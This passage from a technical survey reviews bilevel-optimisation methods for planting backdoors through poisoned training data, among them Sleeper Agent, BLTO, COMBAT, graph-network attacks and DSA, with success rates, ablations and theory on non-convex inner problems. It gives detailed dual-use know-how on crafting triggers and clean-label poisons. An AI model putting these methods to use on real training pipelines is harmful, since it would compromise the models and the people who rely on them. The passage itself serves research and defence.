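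These attacks targeted one image at a time and scaled badly to more. With the budget held at 1%, the success rate per image fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Geiping and colleagues explain that the poisoned images have to match the gradient of every target, which leaves less of the budget for each, and that randomly chosen targets have little in common. A backdoor has to work on far more than four images, but those images all have the trigger in common.

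### Sleeper Agent's bilevel problem

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used gradient matching to plant a backdoor. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a patch that appears only at test time, and the poisoned images belong to the target class and keep their labels. But the victim trains a new network from scratch, and the attacker doesn't know its weights or the details of its training. In the notation of the earlier sections, the attacker's problem is

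$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[ L\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(T(x)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of source-class images, and $\Delta$ limits both the share of images the attacker may alter and the change to each pixel. The outer problem has no term for clean accuracy, unlike the one in the general formulation. Souri and colleagues rely on the clean examples in the victim's training set to preserve clean accuracy, and check afterwards that it has not fallen.

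### Why the attack needs a substitute objective

As in most data poisoning, the direct term of the hypergradient is zero here, because the perturbation $\delta$ affects the outer loss only through the trained weights. A first-order approximation treats those weights as fixed, so it would never change the images.

The same shortcut gives LIRA's supplier a direction for updating the generator because the triggered images depend directly on the generator's parameters. In *Sleeper Agent*, the attacker measures the outer loss on images altered only by the fixed patch.

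Souri and colleagues give a different reason for not solving the problem directly. Computing the response term exactly would mean differentiating through the whole training procedure, which they call intractable for deep networks. Since the exact hypergradient needs too much computation and the approximation that needs the least is useless, the attacker needs a substitute objective.

In gradient matching, $\delta$ appears directly in the training gradient $g_p(\delta)$, so altering an image changes the gradient it produces, and therefore the match, even when the surrogate's weights are fixed. For $g_{\text{adv}}$, Souri and colleagues use the average gradient over many patched source images, hoping that the backdoor will also work on images outside that sample.

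### Results on CIFAR-10

Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim but different starting weights. The table gives averages over randomly chosen pairs of classes, with attack success measured on patched images from the source class.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success |
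|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 92.2% | 85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.2% | 88.0% | 73% |
| VGG11 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 75% |

The standard errors on attack success are about six percentage points, so the ranking of the architectures is uncertain. Some of this spread comes from differences between classes. Souri and colleagues point out that in some classes the object fills most of the picture and may dominate it even with the patch in place. They describe misclassification rates for patched images that range from very low to almost 100%.

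On ResNet-18, attack success fell from 72% with 250 altered images to 50% with 100 and about 25% with 50. Chen and colleagues' early attack did far better with about as few examples, but those examples had false labels and contained the trigger. The two experiments used different data and networks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much an attack weakens without false labels or the trigger in its training data.

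The changes to the training images were also less hidden than the attack's name suggests. Souri and colleagues acknowledge that people can detect changes of up to 16 per pixel, so they repeated the test with a limit of 8. Attack success fell to 37%. The patch covered about 6% of each test image and was easy to see.

In a comparison on networks trained from scratch, with the same class pairs, budget and pixel limit for every method, *Sleeper Agent* averaged an 80% success rate over the three architectures. Saha and colleagues' attack averaged 4%, close to what Schwarzschild and colleagues had found with a tighter pixel limit. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack also averaged 4%, but it was designed to use a visible patch in the training images, which had to be faded to meet the pixel limit.

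Unlike feature collision, gradient matching does not require the poisoned images to have the target label, because an image of any class can in principle contribute to the right gradient. When Souri and colleagues drew the poisoned images from all ten classes, attack success was 42% with 1% of the data altered and 67% with 3%. An attacker could therefore get a patched dog classified as a cat partly by altering correctly labelled pictures of ships and frogs, which would be hard to explain as a simple association between the patch and the label "cat".

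### Choosing the images and retraining the surrogate

Gradient matching alone, with randomly placed patches and randomly chosen images, succeeded only 34% of the time on ResNet-18. Souri and colleagues made two additions to achieve these results, and tested each separately.

Poisoning the images whose training gradients were largest on the surrogate raised attack success to 63%. This probably helps because, as in the numerical example above, two sets of images with the same cosine can move the victim's weights by very different amounts.

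The other addition was to retrain the surrogate periodically on the poisoned data while optimising the images. Without retraining, the attacker matches gradients on a network that has learned only from clean data, whereas the victim's network learns from poisoned data throughout. Retraining alone raised attack success to 59%, and the two additions together raised it to 85%. Retraining more often eventually gave almost no further improvement.

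Retraining partly restores the inner problem. The attacker solves it approximately for the current images, improves the images with the resulting weights fixed, and then solves it again. LIRA alternates similarly between classifier and generator, but alternation alone would be useless here because the original outer loss has zero gradient with respect to $\delta$ when the weights are fixed. The matching objective provides a usable gradient, and retraining updates the weights at which the attacker computes it.

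Souri and colleagues also measured the cosine during the victim's training. It was highest for the full attack, lower for the version without the two additions, and lowest for a clean model. This is consistent with the theory that better alignment produces a stronger backdoor, although three training runs can't show that alignment was the cause.

### ImageNet and unseen architectures

On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, the attack success rate was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Without retraining the surrogate, it was 22% on ResNet-18. Random guessing among a thousand classes would produce the attacker's label 0.1% of the time, so even the weaker attack planted a real backdoor, although most patched images did not activate it.

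Clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points on ImageNet, a surprisingly large drop for so few altered images. The baseline figures for unpoisoned networks appear to come from publicly available networks trained on a different schedule, so the poison may account for only part of the drop.

In all these tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture. When Souri and colleagues made the poisoned CIFAR-10 images with a single ResNet-18 and trained other networks on them, attack success was 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11, less than half the rates in the table. Transfer from VGG11 to ResNet-18 was better, with 57% success.

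Using several surrogates of different architectures helped, as averaging over many networks had helped MetaPoison. Attack success ranged from 42% to 63% when the group excluded the victim's architecture, and from 67% to 85% when the group included it. This gap shows that the poisoned images still depended partly on the networks used to make them. Souri and colleagues retrained the single ResNet-18 surrogate but not the surrogates in these group tests, so the gain over the ResNet-18 came from the variety or number of networks.

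This dependence on surrogates remained typical of the field. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still describes clean-label attacks as generally needing more elaborate optimisation, closer knowledge of the victim's model or substitute data. But *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that a trigger given by a fixed formula, with no surrogate and no training data, outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that limit the change to each image. If that result holds up, an attacker does not need to solve a bilevel problem, even approximately, just because the poisoned images must keep their correct labels.

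## Optimising a trigger against simulated victims, from 2023

In *Sleeper Agent*, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and optimises training images that never contain it. Most papers that now call a backdoor attack bilevel do the reverse. The attacker optimises the trigger itself, adds it to some of the training data, and later adds it to test inputs. The inner problem trains a surrogate model on the poisoned data, and the outer problem improves the trigger according to how well it works on that surrogate:

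$$\min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ L\big(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(T_\xi(x)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\xi) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\xi},\, \theta)$$

Here $T_\xi$ is the function that applies the trigger, $\xi$ denotes its adjustable parameters, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\xi}$ is the attacker's share of the training data with the trigger applied.

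The outer loss depends on $\xi$ in two ways. Changing the trigger changes the test input $T_\xi(x)$, which gives the hypergradient a direct term. It also changes the training data and so the trained model, which gives a response term. In *Sleeper Agent* the direct term was zero, so holding the model fixed gave the attacker a zero gradient. Here, holding the model fixed still gives a direction in which to improve the trigger, and nearly all the attacks in this section rely on this first-order approximation. LIRA's supplier could safely drop the response term because both levels contained the same backdoor loss, but a surrogate here minimises the victim's training loss, so the response term may not be zero.

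### What the attacker misses by holding the surrogate fixed

A first-order update optimises the trigger for the current surrogate, without accounting for how easily the next surrogate would learn it.

For example, suppose the trigger mixes pattern A, with strength $a$, and pattern B, with strength $b$, and a limit on visibility requires $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Any model trained for this task has a sensitivity of 1 to pattern A, with or without poisoning. Its sensitivity to pattern B is 0 at first and $b$ after training on the poisoned data. The trigger's total effect on the trained model is $a + b^2$.

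Suppose the trigger starts at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, where the effect is 1.16. The surrogate's sensitivities to patterns A and B are 1 and 0.6. If these stay fixed, the best trigger combines the patterns in that ratio, with $a \approx 0.86$ and $b \approx 0.51$, so the attacker shifts towards pattern A. The retrained surrogate is then less sensitive to pattern B, and the next update shifts the trigger further. The process ends with pattern A alone and an effect of 1, which is worse than the start. An attacker who anticipated the retraining would maximise $a + b^2$ directly, choose $a = 0.5$ and $b \approx 0.87$, and get an effect of 1.25.

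The shortcut sometimes works better. If poisoned training produced a sensitivity of $2b$ instead of $b$, first-order updates would settle on an effect of 2, compared with a best possible effect of 2.125. How much effect the attacker loses depends on how readily the model learns new patterns compared with how strongly it already reacts to old ones.

### Why fixed triggers do badly in contrastive learning

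BLTO, the attack by Sun and colleagues on contrastive learning, is the clearest example of this approach. Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images, and someone later trains a classifier on its features using a smaller set of labelled images. The extractor learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. Without the second requirement, it could give every image the same features.

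A fixed trigger on target-class images can exploit the pull between two cropped copies when one contains the trigger and the other shows the object, but the spreading then hinders the attack.

Sun and colleagues measured how close triggered images came to the target class while a network trained on CIFAR-10. They tested SSL backdoor, which uses a fixed patch, and CTRL, two earlier attacks whose triggers are not optimised. Neither brought the triggered images very close at any point in training. The random alterations also weakened CTRL, whose attack success rate on the hundred-class ImageNet subset fell from 36% to 1% when the victim added blurring to the usual alterations.

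### BLTO's two problems

BLTO replaces the fixed trigger with a generator that produces a faint pattern for each image. Let $\phi_\theta$ be the feature extractor, $S$ a measure of similarity, $v_1$ and $v_2$ two random alterations, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of images that the attacker knows to belong to the target class. In the notation used above, the problem is

$$\max_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, r \sim \mathcal{R}}\Big[ S\big(\phi_{\theta^*(\xi)}(v_1(T_\xi(x))),\; \phi_{\theta^*(\xi)}(v_2(r))\big) \Big]$$

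$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\xi) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(\mathcal{D} \cup T_\xi(\mathcal{R}),\, \theta\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss. The inner problem simulates a victim who trains on a dataset in which some target-class images contain the trigger. The outer problem adjusts the generator so that any image with the trigger, whatever it shows, gets features like those of the target class, even after random alteration.

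The trigger therefore has to create an association in the network when it appears on target-class images, and exploit that association when it appears on all other images. BLTO alternates between a few training steps for the surrogate and a few for the generator. The generator's steps hold the surrogate fixed and measure only how well the trigger exploits the association. How well the trigger creates the association affects the generator only indirectly, because the surrogate trains on images with the new trigger in the next round. Sun and colleagues also restart the surrogate from new weights at intervals to avoid poor local optima, much as MetaPoison restarted its networks.

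The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam are contrastive learning methods, and the surrogate always used SimSiam.

| Victim's method | No backdoor | SSL backdoor | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 10% | 21% | 32% | 91% |
| BYOL | 10% | 17% | 24% | 95% |
| SimSiam | 10% | 13% | 35% | 85% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The CTRL figures differ from those in the original CTRL paper. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the victim's training, which reached about 90% clean accuracy in their tests and 80% in the original ones. A fixed trigger's success may therefore depend a good deal on how well the victim is trained.

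Optimising a trigger was not enough by itself. Sun and colleagues also tried Narcissus, a 2022 attack designed for ordinary training with labels. It optimises one pattern for all images against a surrogate model trained on unpoisoned data. Even with pixel changes up to four times as large as BLTO's, it succeeded 73% of the time against SimCLR, 59% against BYOL and 3% against SimSiam.

To test the simulation, Sun and colleagues ran an ablation that optimised the generator without the inner problem. Attack success was 72% on SimCLR, 60% on BYOL and 17% on SimSiam. Adding the inner problem raised all three to at least 85%. The full attack's rate on BYOL is 97% in this comparison but 95% in the main results. Repeatedly retraining the surrogate on poisoned data therefore helps a lot. The comparison doesn't measure what the response term would add, because neither version included it.

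Sun and colleagues attribute the learned triggers' survival to two properties. The patterns cover the whole image, so cropping can't remove them, and they follow the image's content, so they differ from one image to the next and the spreading effect does less to separate them. In one picture from an attack aimed at the class "nautilus", the pattern resembles tentacles. During training, the poisoned images stayed less spread out under BLTO than under the two earlier attacks, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which property of the trigger was responsible.

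### From the surrogate to the victim

A data poisoner can't see the victim's model, so a trigger optimised on a surrogate is only useful if it also works on other models. BLTO's triggers transferred well. Triggers made with a ResNet-18 surrogate had success rates of 87% to 93% on seven other image networks. On the ImageNet subset, a trigger made with a ResNet-34 succeeded 83% of the time against a vision transformer, compared with 96% against another ResNet-34. On MoCo, a fourth method of contrastive learning, BLTO reached 82% and CTRL 27%. The MoCo figures assume that the paper printed this table's contents under another table's caption, which seems clear from the numbers.

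It is harder to say what makes a good surrogate. Using the same method as the victim doesn't always give the best results. Against BYOL victims, triggers from a BYOL surrogate succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for triggers from a SimSiam surrogate. Perhaps some methods give the generator a more useful gradient, though Sun and colleagues don't test this.

They also tested victims whose data differed from the attacker's, by mixing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Attack success was about 96% when a quarter or a half of the victim's images came from CIFAR-10, and 99% when only 1% did. The 99% result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the attacker still poisoned 1% of the whole training set and only poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Practically every CIFAR-10 image the victim saw must therefore have been a truck with the trigger on it, which may have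 made the association easier to learn.

Recent work also extends the inner problem to simulate steps after the surrogate is trained, such as distillation (training one model to imitate another).

### A surrogate that never sees the poison

Some attacks begin with the bilevel problem and then remove its inner level. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) write the attack as a bilevel problem, with limits that keep the trigger to a few pixels and a slight change in each. Solving the inner problem would mean repeatedly training a full model, so they train one ordinary model in advance and use it in place of the poisoned one. They then search for a small pattern that makes this unpoisoned model give the attacker's label.

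The attacker then adds this pattern to 1% of the training images and changes their labels. On CIFAR-10, with about a tenth of the pixels changed, the attack success rate was 98% on a ResNet-18 and 91% on a VGG-16. Random noise within the same limits achieved 3% and 1%. Optimising the pixel values but choosing their positions at random gave 88% and 66%. Position mattered much more on larger photographs of faces, where the full method reached 96% on both networks and optimised values in random positions reached 28% and 42%.

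A trigger optimised against an inaccurate surrogate could still work on the victim. When Gao and colleagues trained the surrogate on a tenth of the data, it classified only 71% of clean images correctly, but the trigger succeeded 97% of the time against a victim trained on the full dataset. With a twentieth of the data, attack success fell to 65%.

These results seem to conflict with BLTO's ablation, in which removing the inner problem greatly weakened the attack. The difference is probably because Gao and colleagues change the labels, whereas BLTO's victim trains without any. A network trained on pictures of every class that carry the pattern, always with the label "aeroplane", can hardly avoid learning the pattern, so the attacker gains less by simulating the training.

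The attacker has optimised the pattern to fool an unpoisoned model, and it may fool other unpoisoned models too. If so, some of the measured success would have occurred without any poisoning.

### Triggers that work without a backdoor

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues encountered and measured this problem in *COMBAT* (2024). Their attack leaves all labels correct and alternates between training a trigger generator and training a surrogate classifier. They call the situation a chicken-and-egg problem, since the attacker needs the victim's model to design the trigger and the trigger to predict the victim's model.

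In the first version, the generator learned to produce small patterns that made the surrogate misclassify images. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the triggers succeeded 95% of the time. But the same triggers succeeded 91% of the time against a network trained on clean data. Poisoning had added only about three percentage points, and the generator had mostly found weaknesses that any such network has, like pattern A in the example above.

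Huynh and colleagues therefore added a term to the generator's loss that requires a separate, unpoisoned classifier to go on labelling triggered images correctly. This made a large difference:

| Victim | First version, poisoned | First version, unpoisoned | With added term, poisoned | With added term, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 95% | 91% | 98% | 7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94% | 93% | 99% | 14% |
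| VGG13 | 93% | 80% | 97% | 5% |

With the added term, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the poisoned data. This table is probably the paper's most useful result for judging other attacks. The first version was hardly a backdoor at all, yet the columns for poisoned victims alone make it look about as good as the second. The same comparison between poisoned and unpoisoned victims would settle how much of LIRA's success comes from planting the backdoor. There is less doubt about BLTO, because Sun and colleagues list success rates of about 10% for unpoisoned networks. If they measured those rates with BLTO's own triggers, they rule out the possibility that the triggers work without poisoning.

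The added term removes one way for the generator to lower its loss without relying on poisoning. It doesn't restore the response term, so the generator's updates still don't account for what the surrogate will learn next.

As in BLTO, retraining the surrogate helped. Huynh and colleagues found that alternating training worked better than training the generator against a fixed, unpoisoned surrogate, most clearly when the triggers were faint. Among clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, COMBAT scored 98%, compared with 89% for Narcissus and 61% for *Sleeper Agent*. The comparison with *Sleeper Agent* is not quite fair, because that attack keeps its trigger out of the training data and was designed for test images from one source class, whereas Huynh and colleagues scored it on all test images.

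COMBAT's triggers usually transferred to other architectures, with success rates of 81% or more in eight of nine tests. The exception was a vision transformer trained on ten ImageNet classes, where the rate was 23%. Huynh and colleagues suggest that 13,000 images are too few to train a transformer properly, and point out that a transformer trained on a much larger set of face photographs was fully vulnerable. Poor training may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the transformer in the failed test classified 81% of clean images correctly, while another, trained on CIFAR-10, had a lower clean accuracy of 77% and an attack success rate of 87%.

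### Graph networks

Two recent attacks on graph neural networks explicitly use the first-order approximation. A graph neural network classifies a node, such as an account in a social network, partly from the nodes it is linked to. In both attacks, the trigger is one or more extra nodes that the attacker links to a target node to get it misclassified, and a generator designs a different trigger for each target.

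*HeteroHBA*, from December 2025, attacks graphs with several kinds of node, such as papers, authors and conferences. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, present BA-Logic, an attack that leaves all labels correct. Both attacks train the surrogate on the poisoned graph for a set number of steps, then update the generator without backpropagating through that training. The reason given in both papers is to save computation.

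BA-Logic starts from the failure of earlier graph attacks when labels are left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, three of which they had to adapt to leave labels unchanged. With 100 poisoned nodes in a citation network, the attack success rates ranged from 22% to 71%, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of them by even one percentage point. To find out why, they used a tool that ranks nodes by their importance to a prediction. On another citation network, trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three most important nodes. The poisoned nodes already had the right neighbours for their class, so the neural network could classify them without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues had given much the same explanation for patched photographs of birds.

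BA-Logic therefore trains its generator to make the surrogate predict the attacker's label and to make that prediction more sensitive to the trigger nodes than to the clean neighbours, by a set margin. With the same simple surrogate throughout, attack success was 95% to 100% on three victim architectures and four datasets, compared with 67% to 72% for the best earlier attack.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that the probability of a successful attack on a node is at most

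$$2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_t - \mu_y\|^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the node's number of neighbours, $\gamma$ the trigger's share of the most important nodes, $S$ the largest possible feature value, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_y$ the average features of the target class and the node's true class. The bound rises with $\gamma$, and they take this as a reason to make triggers more important. However, an upper limit on a probability is informative only when it is below 1. The two averages can differ by at most $2S$ in each feature, so the bound is never smaller than $2d\exp(-2k(1-\gamma)^2)$. For a node with 500 features, five neighbours and $\gamma = 0.4$, this is about 27. The theorem doesn't rule out anything for such a node, and the experiments are much better support for the idea.

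*HeteroHBA* tested its attack on all 27 combinations of three datasets, three victim architectures and three target classes, with success rates from 83% to 100%. Two earlier attacks were far less consistent, and only one of them did better, in one combination. *HeteroHBA* acknowledges that defences which alter the graph's links can noticeably weaken the attack.

Some of the paper's figures for clean accuracy can't be right as printed. On a dataset of films, it reports a clean accuracy of 79% for one architecture without poisoning, and a rise of 25 percentage points after poisoning for one target class, which would make 104%. The comparison may have used a weaker unpoisoned model than the one listed, but either way these figures are poor evidence that the attack leaves clean accuracy intact.

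### Where the best trigger would put its inputs

All these attacks find a trigger by trial against a surrogate. In *DSA* (May 2026), Wang, Li and Wong try to derive what the best trigger would look like. They replace the victim with an ideal, Bayes-optimal classifier, whose output probabilities match the true proportions of labels at every possible input. The solution of the inner problem is then a formula, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate training.

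Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean inputs, meaning how common inputs like $x$ are in clean data, and $q(x)$ the density of triggered inputs. The attacker poisons a share $\rho$ of the data and gives every triggered example the target label. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that an ideal classifier trained on clean data would give to the target label. After poisoning, this probability becomes

$$\mu_{\text{poison}}(x) = \mu(x) + \big(1-\mu(x)\big)\,w(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{\rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,q(x)}$$

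The weight $w(x)$ is the share of training examples at $x$ that are poisoned. The attacker wants it to be close to 1 for triggered inputs, so that the model gives them the target label, and close to 0 for clean inputs, so that the model's predictions on them don't change. Both conditions hold when triggered inputs lie where clean inputs are rare.

Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned, and the clean classifier gives the target label a 5% probability at some triggered input. If clean and triggered inputs are equally dense there, $w$ is 0.01 and the probability rises to about 6%. If clean inputs are a thousand times less dense than triggered ones, $w$ is about 0.91 and the probability rises to 91%.

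The result helps explain some much older attacks. Gu and colleagues' bright pixel sat in a corner that is dark in every clean image, so it moved inputs into an empty region without any optimisation. But almost any consistent pattern, however faint, produces images that never occur in clean data, and an ideal classifier would learn all of them equally well. Real networks don't, and random noise had a success rate of only 3% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In practice, how well a trigger works depends largely on what a network can learn from a limited number of examples, and the analysis leaves this out because its ideal victim has no such limits. Wang and colleagues argue informally that the density that matters is that of the network's internal features, which would partly solve this problem, but their derivation uses the density of the inputs.

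The attack built on this analysis is still bilevel, but its inner problem is unusual because it fits a network to estimate the ratio of $p$ to $q$. The attacker needs this estimate because the ratio is unknown and changes with the trigger. The outer problem then moves the triggered inputs towards regions where clean data are sparse.

Wang and colleagues include the response term. They warn that stopping gradients between the two levels can produce a worse trigger, because the attacker then ignores how the inner solution changes. They compute the term with the implicit formula that Mei and Zhu's attack relied on. They add damping, and they use products with the Hessian to avoid inverting it. The term describes how the density estimate responds to a new trigger, so it captures the victim's response only to the extent that the victim behaves like the ideal classifier.

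On four image datasets the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time, about as often as several simpler attacks with changed labels. After a defence that retrains the poisoned model on a small clean dataset, the simpler attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time, while this one still succeeded 31% to 100% of the time. Its lead over the strongest rival was between 30 and 100 percentage points, a wider range than the 50 to 85 given in the paper's abstract. Wang and colleagues use their theory to explain the lead, arguing that clean data can't correct the model in regions with no clean data.

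COMBAT's first version suggests another explanation. The attacker's loss contains the factor $1-\mu(x)$, so a trigger also scores well if an unpoisoned classifier already gives it the target label, and a further small term rewards this directly. Retraining on clean data would not be expected to remove a weakness that clean training produces. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. They designed triggers using smaller and smaller clean classifiers. Attack success before any defence stayed above 99%, but after one kind of retraining it dropped from 79% with the largest classifier to 13% with the smallest. Triggers that exploit a tiny classifier's weaknesses would be less likely to exploit the victim's. The experiment doesn't rule out the density explanation. Testing the same triggers on a victim trained without any poison would separate the two.

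## What theory says when the inner problem is not convex

Several gradient methods for bilevel problems have convergence proofs, but the proofs assume far more about the inner problem than neural network training satisfies. The outer loss after training, as a function of the attacker's choice $\delta$ alone, is $\Phi(\delta) = F(\theta^*(\delta), \delta)$. A typical theorem gives the number of steps a method needs to find a $\delta$ at which the hypergradient $\nabla\Phi$ has norm below a tolerance $\epsilon$. $\Phi$ is nearly flat at such a point but could be much lower elsewhere, so even where the theorem applies, it can't show that a published trigger is the best possible.

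### Strong convexity and a weaker condition

Most of the proofs assume that the training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters. For a fixed $\delta$, this means that some number $\mu > 0$ satisfies, for any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the tangent at $\theta$, so the loss must rise above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser and an invertible Hessian, so the implicit formula gives the hypergradient.

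The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker. It compares the gradient with the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min \mathcal{L}\big) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The slope can therefore be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt gave it its present name in a 2016 paper, which they look back on in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026). Every strongly convex loss satisfies the condition, and so do some losses that are not convex or have many minimisers. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-\delta)^2$ has a Hessian with no inverse, but half its squared gradient is $(\theta_1+\theta_2-\delta)^2$, which is twice the loss,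 so it satisfies the PL condition with $\mu = 2$.

Karimi and colleagues also list criticisms of the condition. They know of no simple way to check it, and the sum of two functions that satisfy it need not satisfy it. In machine learning, the training loss is a sum over examples, so it may not satisfy the condition even if the loss on each example does.

### How far neural networks meet these conditions

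A neural network's training loss is not strongly convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function, so the best weights are almost never unique.

The PL condition also fails in many cases if it has to hold for all possible weights. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) prove in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* that if a smooth loss satisfies the condition everywhere, its minimisers form a connected set. If that set is bounded, it is a single point. A penalty on large weights keeps the set bounded, so under the condition, a network trained with such a penalty would have only one best setting of its weights. Swapping hidden units within a layer doesn't change the loss, so it would have to leave that setting unchanged. This is possible only if all the units in the layer are identical,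 which is rarely true of a useful network. The argument doesn't strictly cover the many networks whose units apply a function with a kink, because their loss is not smooth.

Removing the penalty creates a different problem, because with logistic loss the minimiser can be infinitely far away (*On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, 2018). For example, the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$ keeps falling as $\theta$ grows. At $\theta = 0$ the PL inequality holds for $\mu$ up to about 0.18, but at $\theta = 10$ it holds only up to about 0.00002, and no positive $\mu$ works for every $\theta$.

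The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition is more likely to hold locally than globally. According to *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025), for a fixed dataset and depth, a sufficiently wide network trained with squared error satisfies it in a ball around its random starting weights. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) argues that very wide networks satisfy a local version across most of parameter space, although their loss is not convex even near a minimum. However, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that in shallow networks with only a few more units than necessary, the condition can fail arbitrarily close to a global minimum.

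These local results help explain why a single training run succeeds. But a bilevel proof needs the condition to hold, with the same $\mu$, for every training problem that arises as the attacker changes $\delta$.

### A jump with no warning in the gradient

Suppose the inner problem minimises $\delta\theta$ over $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The solution jumps from $\theta = 1$ when $\delta$ is negative to $\theta = -1$ when $\delta$ is positive. At $\delta = 0$ the inner loss is zero everywhere, so every $\theta$ in the range is a solution. The inner loss is linear in $\theta$ and therefore convex, so the jump comes from its lack of curvature.

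Let the attacker's outer loss be $\theta + 0.1(\delta+1)^2$. The attacker would like $\theta$ to be $-1$, but pays for moving $\delta$ away from $-1$. After training, the outer loss is

$$\Phi(\delta) = \begin{cases} \;\;\,1 + 0.1(\delta+1)^2 & \text{if } \delta < 0\\ -1 + 0.1(\delta+1)^2 & \text{if } \delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

An attacker at $\delta = -0.5$ has a loss of 1.025. The inner solution is constant nearby, so the response term is zero and the hypergradient is $+0.1$. Gradient descent therefore leads to $\delta = -1$ and a loss of 1, whereas moving $\delta$ just above zero would have reduced the loss to about $-0.9$. The hypergradient is correct wherever it exists, but it contains no information about the break at $\delta = 0$.

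In *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) use nearly the same example, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, to show that $\Phi$ can be discontinuous and have no stationary point when the inner problem is merely convex. They also prove that if the set of inner solutions is non-empty, closed and bounded for every $\delta$, then $\Phi$ is continuous for every continuous outer loss exactly when that set varies continuously with $\delta$.

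Adding a little curvature removes the break. The inner loss $\delta\theta + 0.005\,\theta^2$ is strongly convex, and its solution falls steadily from 1 to $-1$ as $\delta$ rises from $-0.01$ to $0.01$. This does not help the attacker at $-0.5$, because the hypergradient there is still $+0.1$ and following it still leads to the poor local minimum at $-1$.

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, develop this kind of fix for inner problems that are convex but not strongly convex. They solve a series of problems with less and less added curvature and smoothing, and prove that, under certain local conditions, the limit is a stationary point of the original problem. One of these conditions makes the inner solution unique near the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover $\delta = 0$ in the jump example.

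### Which model the victim ends up with

When the inner problem has several solutions, $\Phi(\delta)$ has no definite value until someone decides which solution counts. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, describe the two standard choices. If $S(\delta)$ is the set of inner solutions, they are

$$\Phi_{\text{opt}}(\delta) = \inf_{\theta\in S(\delta)} F(\theta,\delta), \qquad \Phi_{\text{pess}}(\delta) = \sup_{\theta\in S(\delta)} F(\theta,\delta)$$

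The optimistic reading uses the inner solution that is best for the outer player, and the pessimistic reading uses the worst. At $\delta = 0$ in the jump example, the loss is $-0.9$ under the optimistic reading and $1.1$ under the pessimistic one. The attacker's best choice under the optimistic reading is $\delta = 0$. Under the pessimistic reading there is no best choice, because the loss approaches $-0.9$ as $\delta$ falls towards zero, then jumps to $1.1$ at zero.

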